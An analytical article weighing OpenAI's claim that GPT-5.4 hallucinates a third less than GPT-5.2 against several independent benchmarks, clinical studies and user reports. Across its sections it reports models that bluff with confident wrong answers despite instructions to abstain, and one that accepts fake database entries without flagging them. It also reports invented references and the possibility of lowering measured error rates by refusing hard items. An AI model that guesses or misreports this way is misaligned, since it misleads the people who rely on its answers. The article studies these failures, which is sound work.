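GPT-5.2 gave more correct answers and fewer wrong ones at medium reasoning effort than with no reasoning. At xhigh, it gave six more correct answers per 100 questions than at medium, but also seven more wrong ones. One possible reason is that a model that reasons for longer is more likely to find a candidate answer and then reason its way into accepting it.

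The comparison at xhigh may therefore not apply to people who use lower settings. GPT-5.4 may also reason for longer than GPT-5.2 does at xhigh, which could explain some of the extra guessing.

### Why this doesn't contradict OpenAI's figures

OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, but the hallucination rate on AA-Omniscience rose from 79.7% to 88.6%, a relative increase of 11%. Both can be true because OpenAI's rate is the share of all claims that are false, while the hallucination rate excludes correct answers from its denominator.

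Suppose someone asks each model 100 everyday questions, and GPT-5.2 can answer 90 of them while GPT-5.4 can answer 94. On the rest, each model guesses wrongly as often as it did on the AA-Omniscience questions it couldn't answer.

| Invented case | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions the model knows | 90 | 94 |
| Questions it doesn't know | 10 | 6 |
| Hallucination rate | 79.7% | 88.6% |
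| Wrong answers | 8.0 | 5.3 |

In this hypothetical example, GPT-5.4 gives a third fewer wrong answers even though it is more likely to guess when it doesn't know. That requires the number of questions it doesn't know to fall by 40%. On AA-Omniscience, the corresponding number fell by only 11%, from 56.2 to 50.0 per 100. The example therefore shows that the results are compatible, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's 33% figure.

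The closest match to OpenAI's claim-level rate is the share of definite answers that were wrong, because each AA-Omniscience answer is essentially a single claim. That share fell by 7%, which is still far from 33%. Several other differences between the tests could account for the rest:

- AA-Omniscience questions are meant to be hard for anyone but an expert, while OpenAI's prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT users.
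- OpenAI probably gave its models web access. A model that can search doesn't need to remember the answer, and GPT-5.4 may be better at searching.
- Artificial Analysis told the models to abstain unless they were confident. ChatGPT users rarely do that.
- A long ChatGPT answer contains many claims, and the model can choose to leave out the doubtful ones. An AA-Omniscience question asks for one specific fact.

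GPT-5.5's results are further evidence that the tests measure different things. On AA-Omniscience, it had an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86%, which works out to 37 wrong answers per 100 questions. About 39% of its definite answers were wrong, a relative reduction of 16% from GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 thus improved more than GPT-5.4 had on this test, but less on flagged conversations (23% against 33%).

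The AA-Omniscience result is more relevant for a developer who uses GPT-5.4 without a search tool to look up obscure facts. It suggests that switching from GPT-5.2 would bring more correct answers, about as many wrong ones and fewer "I don't know" responses.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

AA-Omniscience was a response to an argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Tauman Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI. The paper argued that some errors are to be expected when a model learns from text. A person's birthday, for example, doesn't follow from any general pattern, so a model may well get it wrong if it appears only once in the training text. But this doesn't explain why the model gives a date instead of answering "I don't know".

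Kalai and colleagues blamed the way developers score their models. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 10% chance of guessing right scores 0.1 points on average by guessing and zero by abstaining, so it should always guess. Developers who train and select models to do well on such benchmarks end up with models that bluff. The researchers proposed penalizing wrong answers on mainstream benchmarks and telling the models how large the penalty is.

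Suppose that a wrong answer costs k points and the model has a probability q of being right. Guessing beats abstaining if:

q − k(1 − q) > 0, or q > k / (1 + k)

If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with any chance of being right raises the expected score. The AA-Omniscience index deducts one point for a wrong answer, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With a three-point penalty, the threshold would be 75%.

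The choice of penalty can change which model scores highest. The table shows scores under three penalties, with GPT-5.1 at high effort and the other two models at xhigh.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 points | 37.6 | 43.8 | 50.0 |
| 1 point | 5.6 | −1.0 | 5.7 |
| 3 points | −58.5 | −90.6 | −82.9 |

GPT-5.4 beats GPT-5.2 at every penalty for wrong answers because it gave more correct answers without giving more wrong ones. GPT-5.1 has almost the same index as GPT-5.4, but it reached that index with 38 correct and 32 wrong answers per 100 questions, and abstained or was partially correct on the other 30. Someone who would act on the answers without checking them might well prefer GPT-5.1.

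The AA-Omniscience results fit part of Kalai and colleagues' argument. Artificial Analysis told GPT-5.4 that abstaining was better than being wrong, but the model still gave a definite answer to 94% of the questions. One would expect this if training had taught the model to guess and a line of instructions couldn't undo that.

However, benchmark scoring can't be the whole explanation. Developers all faced the same public benchmarks in 2025, but Jackson and colleagues measured hallucination rates of 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort. Developers evidently had a lot of freedom to decide how much their models should guess. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 six months after its own researchers had published the argument, yet GPT-5.4 guessed more than GPT-5.2.

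Penalties also have problems, because a model can do well by abstaining. A model that abstained from every question would have scored 0 on the index and come fourth of the 36 models in the original test. The hallucination rate is even easier to lower this way, so a low rate is useful only if the model also knows a lot. In the September 2026 version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, at 1%.

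Another objection, a commercial one, is that users may prefer a chatbot that always answers to one that often says it doesn't know. A guess can also be useful to someone who will check it anyway. Artificial Analysis accepts this in its launch post, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), for tasks such as coding, where an attempt that might not work can still be worth making, but not for factual information. The distinction is reasonable because running code often reveals that it is broken, whereas nothing about a wrong date shows that it is wrong.

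Artificial Analysis has since given developers a stronger reason to reduce guessing. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy makes up 10% of its Intelligence Index, and 100% minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. For a model with GPT-5.4's results, guessing instead of abstaining would raise this combined score only if the guess were about 90% likely to be right.

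### The test in autumn 2026

Newer models did far better. In September, GPT-6 Astra led the original version of the test with an index of 44 at high effort, while GPT-5.4 scored 5.7 at xhigh effort.

In October, Artificial Analysis moved to a new version of the test and renamed the index the "net score". On its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 54 and Claude Opus 5.5 was second with 48. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, and Artificial Analysis reported 50% for Opus 5.5. These figures imply that Carbon answered about 59 of every 100 questions correctly and five wrongly, while Opus answered about 65 correctly and 17 wrongly.

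Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. In November, Artificial Analysis reported a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. That is well below GPT-5.4's 88.6%, but GPT-6.2 Astra still guessed much more than Gemini 4 Argon.

The v1.1 figures are not strictly comparable with those for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The new version has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. Artificial Analysis removed "saturated" questions, which had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and cautioned that most models score lower as a result.

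There is no simple way to convert scores between the versions, because the revision didn't affect every model equally. Claude Fable 5.1's score rose from 43 to 46, and its accuracy rose from 67% to 68%. If Artificial Analysis had only dropped 3,000 questions that Fable 5.1 could answer, the model's accuracy would have fallen to about 34%, so the revision must have involved more than removing easy questions.

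Losing easy questions should affect hallucination rates less than it affects accuracy, because hallucination rates exclude correct answers. The drop from GPT-5.4's 88.6% to Argon's 4% is also too large for the new questions to plausibly explain. But the gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra is smaller, and measuring it properly would require running both models on the same version of the test.

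## Other independent benchmarks that scored both models

AA-Omniscience mainly tests whether a model misremembers obscure facts. Other independent benchmarks test whether it adds things to a summary that aren't in the original document, cites sources that don't support its claims, or answers a nonsensical question as if it made sense. The scores below cover GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.4, so they neither confirm nor contradict OpenAI's 33% figure. They show where GPT-5.2 was weak and how well GPT-5.4 would have to do on the same tests to match that figure.

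### Short questions, with guessing encouraged

SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short factual questions on subjects from politics to music. "In what year did construction of the Forth Bridge begin?" would fit the format. Google made the benchmark from an older OpenAI test by removing near-duplicates, balancing the topics and correcting the answer key. A grader model marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted.

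The research group Epoch AI runs the test itself. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* page lists a score of 37% for the model, compared with 46% for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released 17 days earlier. With 1,000 questions, the 95% margin of error for that gap is about four points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The best model on Epoch AI's list now scores 94%.

Since 27 August 2026, Epoch AI has told every model taking the benchmark that it is "a guessing game, not a test" and that a guess is more useful than "I don't know". Epoch AI added this instruction because scores depended heavily on how willing a model was to guess, according to its *SimpleQA Verified* page. Without it, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Models given the instruction declined under 1% on average. Epoch AI retired its older scores, so GPT-5.2's 37% should come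 from a run with the instruction.

This makes the test a good complement to AA-Omniscience, where it was hard to tell how much of GPT-5.4's result came from knowing more and how much from guessing more. If both models answer nearly every question, a difference in their scores mostly reflects what they know. On AA-Omniscience, the number of questions without a correct answer fell by 11% from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The same reduction on this test would give GPT-5.4 a score of about 44%, and a 33% reduction would give it about 58%.

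Google scores the test differently, using the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of the questions the model attempted. If c is the share of all questions answered correctly and a is the share attempted, this works out to:

F1 = 2c / (1 + a)

If a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 20 wrongly, and declines the other 40, its accuracy is 40% and its F1 score is 50%. If it instead guesses on those 40 and gets four right, its accuracy, which Epoch AI reports, rises to 44%, but its F1 score, which Google reports, falls to 44%. A guess raises the F1 score only if its chance of being right is more than half the current score, which is 25% in this example. GPT-5.4 abstained less than GPT-5.2 on AA-Omniscience, so the two measures could well rank the models differently if both models answer without Epoch AI's instruction.

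The questions are also public, so a model may have seen them with their answers during training. Epoch AI suspects this of one model, Qwen3-Max-Instruct. GPT-5.4 is newer than GPT-5.2 and may have had more opportunity to learn the answers, so a small gain wouldn't necessarily mean it knew more about the world.

### Long conversations with sources

HalluHard is closer to OpenAI's test because models write longer answers and can search the web in some runs. Researchers in Lausanne and Tübingen built it from 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. The models have to cite sources, and an AI grader checks whether those sources support what the models wrote.

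Each conversation has several turns, so an error in one answer can lead to errors in later ones. A user might ask for court rulings on who is liable when a bridge collapses, and then ask about the judge's reasoning in one of them. If the model invented that ruling, it will probably invent the reasoning too.

The original results include GPT-5.2 Thinking but not GPT-5.4:

| Hallucination rate | Without web search | With web search | Relative reduction |
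| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 53.8% | 38.2% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0% | 30.2% | 50% |

Web search cut GPT-5.2's hallucination rate by 29% (15.6 percentage points), almost as much as the 33% reduction that OpenAI reported for the change to GPT-5.4. The drop is far outside the margin of error, which is about four points if the conversations are independent. Comparing GPT-5.2 without search to GPT-5.4 with search could therefore show an improvement of nearly a third even if the models were equally good.

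Search also changed which model was better. GPT-5.2 hallucinated less than Claude Opus 4.5 without search and more with it.

GPT-5.2's 38.2% on HalluHard is also much higher than the error rates OpenAI found on ordinary ChatGPT prompts, where 5.8% of the model's answers with web access contained a major error. HalluHard counts errors differently, but the size of the gap suggests that GPT-5.2 could also have had a high error rate on OpenAI's flagged prompts. That rate would still have to be about 80%, roughly twice the HalluHard rate, for independent errors alone to explain why OpenAI's two percentages differ so much.

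### Staying within a document

Vectara, which sells tools for building AI systems that answer from documents, tells models to summarize more than 7,700 articles using only what is in each one. A summary can be unfaithful to its article even if every statement in it is true. For example, if an article says construction of the Forth Bridge began in 1872 and the summary gives the correct year, 1882, the summary is unfaithful. A grader that checks facts on the web, as OpenAI's probably does, would rate that summary above one that kept 1872.

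Vectara's own detection model, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. Any summary that scores below 0.5 counts as hallucinated, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do.

Refusals don't count toward the rate, so a model can lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. About half of Vectara's articles are simple, such as news stories, and half are complex, such as technical manuals. A model that hallucinated in 5% of its summaries of simple articles and 15% of its summaries of complex ones would have an overall rate of 10%. If it refused one in five of the complex articles, its rate would fall to 9.4%, even though its summaries were no better. Vectara reports the share of articles each model summarized, so readers can check for this.

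Vectara published its first results on these articles in November 2025, before OpenAI released GPT-5.2. The small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, while two much stronger models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, hallucinated in more than 10% and in 13.6% of their summaries. So although GPT-5.4 is more capable than GPT-5.2, it may not be more faithful to documents.

The test uses enough articles that, for models with rates around 10%, a difference of about one percentage point would exceed the 95% margin of error. But more articles don't correct for any systematic mistakes by HHEM, such as marking reasonable paraphrases as unsupported. Vectara also sells HHEM and a tool for correcting hallucinations, so it has an interest in showing that hallucinations are common, but this gives it no reason to favor one OpenAI model over the other.

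FACTS, from Google DeepMind (2025), is a suite of four accuracy tests. The Grounding test measures whether answers stick to the material in the prompt, the Parametric test what models remember, and the Search test how well they use the web. The fourth test is about images. The suite has 3,513 public examples, plus a private set that makes it harder for developers to raise their scores by training on the questions. Kaggle, a data science platform owned by Google, runs the tests and publishes the leaderboard.

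GPT-5.2 ranked first on Grounding on 25 March 2026, with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led Search with 85.56% and Parametric with 78.93%. GPT-5.4 had been out for 20 days by then, so either Kaggle had not yet scored it on Grounding or it had scored no higher than GPT-5.2. If it had scored no higher, GPT-5.4 did not improve at a task that matters a great deal in office work, which is the subject of the passage where OpenAI announced the 33%.

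### Questions that make no sense

A model can also go wrong by accepting a question it should reject. BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, has 100 nonsensical questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics. In one of them, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, the model has to work out how much of the variation in a company's quarterly EBITDA, a measure of profit, came from the font weight of its invoices and how much from the colors of its financial dashboards.

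A good answer would point out that neither meaningfully affects profit, but a model might instead attribute 60% of the variation to the font. A grader that searches the web may be unable to refute that figure, as with the numbers GPT-5.2 invented for missing charts. BullshitBench could show whether GPT-5.4 makes this kind of error less often than GPT-5.2.

According to Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes, BullshitBench covers more than 80 models, many at several levels of reasoning effort. Three AI judges grade each answer as clear pushback, partial pushback or acceptance of the nonsense, and the score is the average of their grades. The judges agree on about 80% of the answers. Claude models took nine of the top ten places, and one of Alibaba's Qwen models took the other.

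One of the three judges is GPT-5.2, which means it grades its own answers in a comparison with GPT-5.4. Averaging its grades with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reduces any bias but doesn't remove it. If GPT-5.2 gave one of its own answers the top grade when the answer deserved the bottom one, the average for that answer would still rise by a third of the scale. Recalculating the averages without GPT-5.2's grades would show whether they affect the result.

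Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2* argues more broadly that the test rewards a blunt style of refusal as well as the ability to spot nonsense. Someone asking about invoice fonts might be better served by a model that briefly notes the problem and then explains what does affect profit, but the judges could give that answer only partial credit. If GPT-5.4 were more accommodating than GPT-5.2, it could score lower even if it spotted the nonsense just as often.

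The statistical evidence for this criticism is less convincing. Ashita Orbis found that the more often a model's results matched those of a top scorer, the higher its own score was, with correlations above 0.95. But if a top scorer pushes back on nearly every question, matching it is nearly the same as scoring well, so the correlation would be high even if the test measured only the ability to spot nonsense. A better check would be to have people judge separately whether each answer recognized the problem and how firmly it refused.

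With only 100 questions, a gap between two models near the middle of the scale would have to be about 14 points to exceed the margin of error. Counting the questions on which the models differ can give a smaller margin. Suppose that GPT-5.2 rejected the premise of 40 questions and GPT-5.4 rejected 50:

- If GPT-5.4 alone rejected 20 questions and GPT-5.2 alone rejected 10, the margin is about 11 points, so the gap of 10 could be due to chance.
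- If GPT-5.4 alone rejected 11 and GPT-5.2 alone rejected one, the margin is about six or seven points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

The individual answers on BullshitBench are public, so anyone can do this count for any two models Gostev has tested. The count should use the same reasoning effort for both. Taking each model's best result would favor a model tested at more settings, which would have more chances of a lucky score.

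### What a 33% reduction would look like

The table shows how often GPT-5.2 failed on each test, and how often GPT-5.4 would fail if its rate were 33% lower, as OpenAI found. There is no particular reason to expect OpenAI's figure to hold on other tests, but it gives a point of comparison for GPT-5.4's scores.

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 with 33% fewer failures | Margin of error for the difference |
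| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SimpleQA Verified | 63% | 42% | About 4 points |
| HalluHard, without web search | 53.8% | 36.0% | About 4 points |
| HalluHard, with web search | 38.2% | 25.6% | About 4 points |
| FACTS Grounding | 23.8% | 16.0% | About 4 points |

(The margin for FACTS Grounding assumes that the test includes a quarter of the suite's public examples. The private ones would make it smaller.)

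All four tests are large enough to detect a 33% reduction. They could also detect an 18% reduction, like the one OpenAI reported for full answers, though only barely on FACTS Grounding.

A statistically significant difference could come from web access or reasoning effort rather than the model. SimpleQA Verified scores also depend on the instruction about guessing, which Epoch AI changed in August, so a GPT-5.4 score from before then would not be fairly comparable with GPT-5.2's 37%.

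## What users and professionals found in practice

In one of the most careful professional checks of GPT-5.4, two gastroenterologists found no factual inaccuracies in 24 answers. They didn't check GPT-5.2, and few studies have tested both models. Users' reports conflict, and the improvement OpenAI reported is too small for most people to notice in their own use.

### Doctors who checked the answers

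In April 2026, Jiang, Sun and Chen asked five chatbots 24 questions that patients might have about acute pancreatitis, a sudden inflammation of the pancreas (*Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information*, 2026). Two gastroenterologists rated the answers with the models' names removed, and a third doctor settled disagreements. An answer counted as inaccurate if it contained a clinically incorrect or misleading statement or went against treatment guidelines. Of the 120 answers, 16 were inaccurate. Nine of those came from DeepSeek-V3.2 and none from GPT-5.4 Thinking.

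GPT-5.2 might also have made no errors in 24 answers. OpenAI found major errors in 5.8% of GPT-5.2's answers to ordinary prompts with web access. At that rate, a model would have about a 24% chance of making no errors in 24 answers. If GPT-5.4's rate were 18% lower, its chance would be about 31%. Zero errors in 24 answers is compatible with any true error rate up to about 12%.

The answers may also not have come from GPT-5.4. Jiang and colleagues signed out of "Google and other personal accounts" before asking each question. If they also signed out of ChatGPT, they may have tested a different model, because OpenAI had launched GPT-5.4 Thinking only for paying subscribers. GPT-5.3 Instant remained the default for everyday conversations, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT just got another brain boost with GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

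Other clinicians rated GPT-5.2 but not GPT-5.4. In *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension*, three senior doctors gave GPT-5.2's answers on ten cases a median score of 6.0 out of 7, compared with 6.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scores combine five aspects of clinical performance, so they can't be converted into an error rate.

*EHR-RobustGym* (2026), a benchmark on hospital records, shows how GPT-5.4 can make errors even when it has the right information. One question asked when a hospital had recorded a certain heart test for the second time during a patient's stay. GPT-5.4, at the xhigh reasoning setting, retrieved the complete list of four procedures. It then mistook a position in the list for a second occurrence of the test and gave an answer that the records didn't support. The paper describes three such cases, selected to illustrate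 how these errors happen rather than how often.

### Exams and whole projects

*Evaluating AI performance on end-to-end data science projects* is a rare study that includes both models. Each model produced five projects, and an automatic grader scored every project three times. GPT-5.4 scored slightly higher than GPT-5.2, with both at around 36 of 45 points. Five projects per model are too few to show that such a small difference is real, and the grader scored whole projects rather than counting false statements.

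One paper tested GPT-5.2 on a medical exam and another tested GPT-5.4, but the exams differed too much for the scores to show which model is more accurate. In *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes*, GPT-5.2 Thinking answered 193 questions from a British exam for hospital doctors three times each and got 97.2% of the 579 answers right. In *Benchmarking large language models*, GPT-5.4 got 66.1% of 1,053 practice questions right on a Chinese exam in radiation oncology technology. GPT-4o scored 56.7% on the same questions, and two versions of DeepSeek scored over 98%. The language, the subject or DeepSeek's prior exposure to the questions could explain the gap between DeepSeek and the GPT models.

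The British exam also shows that improvements are hard to detect when models make few mistakes. GPT-5.2 Instant gave 30 wrong answers and GPT-5.2 Thinking gave 16, which is 47% fewer, but the difference was statistically significant on only one of the study's two tests. If GPT-5.4 made a third fewer mistakes than GPT-5.2 Thinking, it would give about 11 wrong answers, and the exam would be too short to distinguish that improvement from chance.

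### Invented references

References are a good test of factual accuracy because a librarian or researcher can look each one up. The available checks cover the models on either side of GPT-5.4:

- *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* found some inaccuracy in 69% of GPT-5.3's references on the intensive care of brain injuries and similar conditions. GPT-5.3 had made up 27% of the references entirely.
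- *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* found that 11 of 45 references were fully accurate. Another 19 were real but had clear errors, and the researchers couldn't verify the other 15.
- *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology I* (2026) found no mistakes in 44 references from ChatGPT Pro 5.5.

GPT-5.4 Thinking could fall anywhere between these results. The only GPT-5.3 chat model answers quickly, while Pro models take the longest, so much of the difference may come from reasoning and search rather than the two months between releases. Physics papers may also be easier to find than medical ones, but the subject alone can't explain GPT-5.3's poor result, because DeepSeek-V3 had inaccuracies in only 23% of its references on the same intensive care topics.

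### Journalists' tests

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organization, asked chatbots about dubious claims just before it published its own articles on them. In the first five months of the trial, which began in February 2026, it recorded 39 major errors. ChatGPT was involved in nine, all about pictures or video. In one case, it described a clip from a video game as real footage of Israel's missile defenses.

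Full Fact used "ChatGPT 5" through the API without choosing a version, so its results can't be attributed to GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.2. It also reported how many errors it found but not how many questions it asked, so an error rate can't be calculated. OpenAI objected that the API differs from what ordinary ChatGPT users see, and that Full Fact had supplied links to social media posts instead of the images. The missing images are a reasonable explanation for the errors, but a model that can't see an image should decline to assess it rather than say it is genuine.

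In a larger test, reported in the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists at public broadcasters evaluated more than 3,000 answers about the news and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them. The test predates both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2, so it can't be used to compare them.

Hands-on reviews of GPT-5.4 mostly assessed qualities other than factual accuracy. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT-5.4 is OpenAI's fastest model yet* praised its reasoning on seven prompts, including ones about a family vacation and a newsletter launch, but the reviewer didn't report checking any facts. Briefly's *I tested GPT-5.4, and the answers were really good*, a digest of a ZDNET review, mentions deeper analysis and a tendency to answer questions the reviewer hadn't asked.

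In *GPT-5.4 beat human performance on desktop tasks*, the newsletter writer Nate B. Jones compared GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using judges who didn't know which model had written what. He also asked whether he should walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. GPT-5.4 Thinking recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed. A grader that checks one claim at a time might find nothing false in that answer, since 100 meters is a short walk.

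*GPT-5.4 Let Mickey Mouse Into a Production Database. Nobody Noticed*, a study guide to Jones's tests, reports that GPT-5.4 in thinking mode tied for first on factual accuracy and on how well its confidence matched its knowledge. In auto mode, where ChatGPT decides whether to use a thinking model, it came last and invented future Nobel laureates. GPT-5.3 Instant was still the default model, so it may well have produced those answers. Many people who thought they were judging GPT-5.4 could also have been judging GPT-5.3 Instant.

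The guide's title comes from a test in which GPT-5.4 had to turn 465 assorted files into a database. It processed 461 of them but accepted "Mickey Mouse" as a customer, along with a $25,000 car wash, and listed 278 customers instead of 176. The fake entries were already in the files, and GPT-5.4 failed to flag them. That kind of error matters in office work, but OpenAI's test of factual errors didn't measure it.

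### What users reported

Mowshowitz's commentary, *GPT-5.4 Is A Substantial Upgrade*, collects dozens of reactions from the days after the launch. He thought the model was excellent at assembling facts. Nabeel S. Qureshi called it "thorough search, precise, not prone to errors", and Knud Berthelsen found it much better at search. Clarissa Adjoint described it as "a notably more thorough fact-checker" in Codex, where it had started comparing her class notes on programming with the Linux manual pages.

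Qureshi, Berthelsen and Adjoint did not compare GPT-5.4's error rate with GPT-5.2's. Qureshi mentioned GPT-5.2 only when discussing speed, Berthelsen seems to have compared GPT-5.4 with Claude Opus 4.6, and Adjoint wrote about how the model worked rather than how often it was right.

GPT-5.4 can also miss errors and flag correct sentences when it does check. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4 could find sentences in which people had made factual errors. GPT-5.4 found 52% of them, and only 41% of the sentences it flagged contained an error. At those rates, it would wrongly flag about 75 sentences for every 100 that contained errors. Adjoint's notes were probably easier to check because GPT-5.4 could compare them with the manual pages.

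The complaints are no better documented. One user, Yua, reported a "drop on accuracy" in everything except social conversation, but gave no examples. Another, armistice, liked GPT-5.4 but found it "a bit of a smooth talker" and had concerns about its honesty. Rasmus Fonnesbæk inferred lower accuracy from the model's poor results on BullshitBench, but still used it because its search was better than Claude's.

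In mathematics, Acer thought GPT-5.4 Pro was worse than GPT-5.2 Pro because it was "more careless", though more creative and better at science in general. A user called Chaitin's goose, who had tried the version below Pro, saw no major improvement in understanding or proofs since GPT-5.2 but said it was better at getting the right answer. Both reports could be right, since a model can reach the right result more often while making more slips, and the Pro and Thinking versions may differ. Acer's complaint also doesn't conflict with the 33% figure, because that figure probably describes GPT-5.4 Thinking on ordinary users' prompts.

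Lawyers' impressions were favorable. Tim Schnabel considered GPT-5.4 Pro the best model yet for legal analysis, but noted that its replies were generally shorter than GPT-5.2 Pro's, which could by itself reduce the number of errors. For its launch announcement, OpenAI selected a quote from a customer who reported a score of 91% on BigLaw Bench, the customer's own test of legal work, and praised the model for "maintaining accuracy across lengthy contracts".

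A collection like this can show what people like and where a model fails, but it is a poor measure of how often the model is wrong. People post when something delights or annoys them, and Mowshowitz warned that his followers probably lean toward Anthropic. Few users check every claim, so they may judge accuracy by links, confident prose or a pleasant tone, all of which can mislead. In the pancreatitis study, Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.2's answers were the easiest to read but contained the most inaccuracies. Better search tends to make answers more accurate, but users can't tell by how much from the number of sources they see.

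### The wrong knowledge cutoff

User reports are more convincing when other people can reproduce the error. One such error concerns GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. The user dmarkin reported on OpenAI's developer forum (*gpt-5.4 system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*) that the API model gave its cutoff as June 2024. OpenAI's documentation lists the cutoff as 31 August 2025.

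dmarkin traced the date to the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. Developers can write their own, but dmarkin pointed out that OpenAI also adds a built-in one to API requests. Asked about it, GPT-5.4 replied that its system prompt gave the cutoff as June 2024.

A model can invent a description of its own instructions, so that description isn't proof. But another developer had got GPT-5.4 to give news from as late as June 2025 without a web search, which a model that had learned nothing after June 2024 couldn't have done. A third person on the forum reproduced the wrong date, agreed that the built-in prompt could be influencing the answer and promised to raise it with "the team". The mistake therefore almost certainly came from the instructions rather than from gaps in what GPT-5.4 had learned.

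A grader that looked up the cutoff online would mark this claim as false, but a test of faithfulness to a given text, like Vectara's, would not, because GPT-5.4 was repeating its instructions. OpenAI could correct the error by editing one line of those instructions, without retraining the model.

According to dmarkin, the wrong date also led GPT-5.4 to refuse to "state reliably" facts from after June 2024, so developers could lose access to 14 months of its knowledge. A test of factual knowledge would count those refusals as abstentions, which would make the model look less knowledgeable but not less truthful.

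### How many answers a user would need to check

Suppose that 10% of GPT-5.2's answers to a particular user contain an error. A reduction of 18% would bring the rate down to 8.2%, or about two fewer bad answers in every 100. If p₁ is the old rate and p₂ the new one, the number of answers needed from each model for that difference to exceed its 95% margin of error is:

n = 1.96² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

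With error rates of 10% and 8.2%, a user who checked about 1,960 answers from each model would have only about an even chance of detecting the improvement, because luck could make the measured difference smaller than the true one. Checking those 3,920 answers would take about eight weeks of full-time work at five minutes each. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, the user would need about 4,000 answers from each model.

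If both models answered the same questions, and GPT-5.4 also missed half of those that GPT-5.2 missed, about 970 questions would be enough instead of 1,960.

With fewer answers, many users would get the wrong impression. The table shows how often each model would appear better if the true error rates were 10% and 8.2% and the user spotted every error.

| Answers checked from each model | GPT-5.4 looks better | No difference | GPT-5.4 looks worse |
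| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 47% | 22% | 31% |
| 100 | 62% | 9% | 29% |
| 500 | 83% | 3% | 15% |
| 2,000 | 97% | Under 1% | 2% |

If many people carefully checked 100 answers from each model, nearly three in ten would conclude that GPT-5.4 was less accurate than GPT-5.2, even though it was more accurate for all of them. Yua and Qureshi could therefore both be describing GPT-5.4 honestly, despite their opposite verdicts.

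Real users miss many errors, which makes the change even harder to see. If they noticed only one bad answer in five, they would see error rates of 2% and 1.64%, and would need about 10,600 answers from each model to detect the difference.
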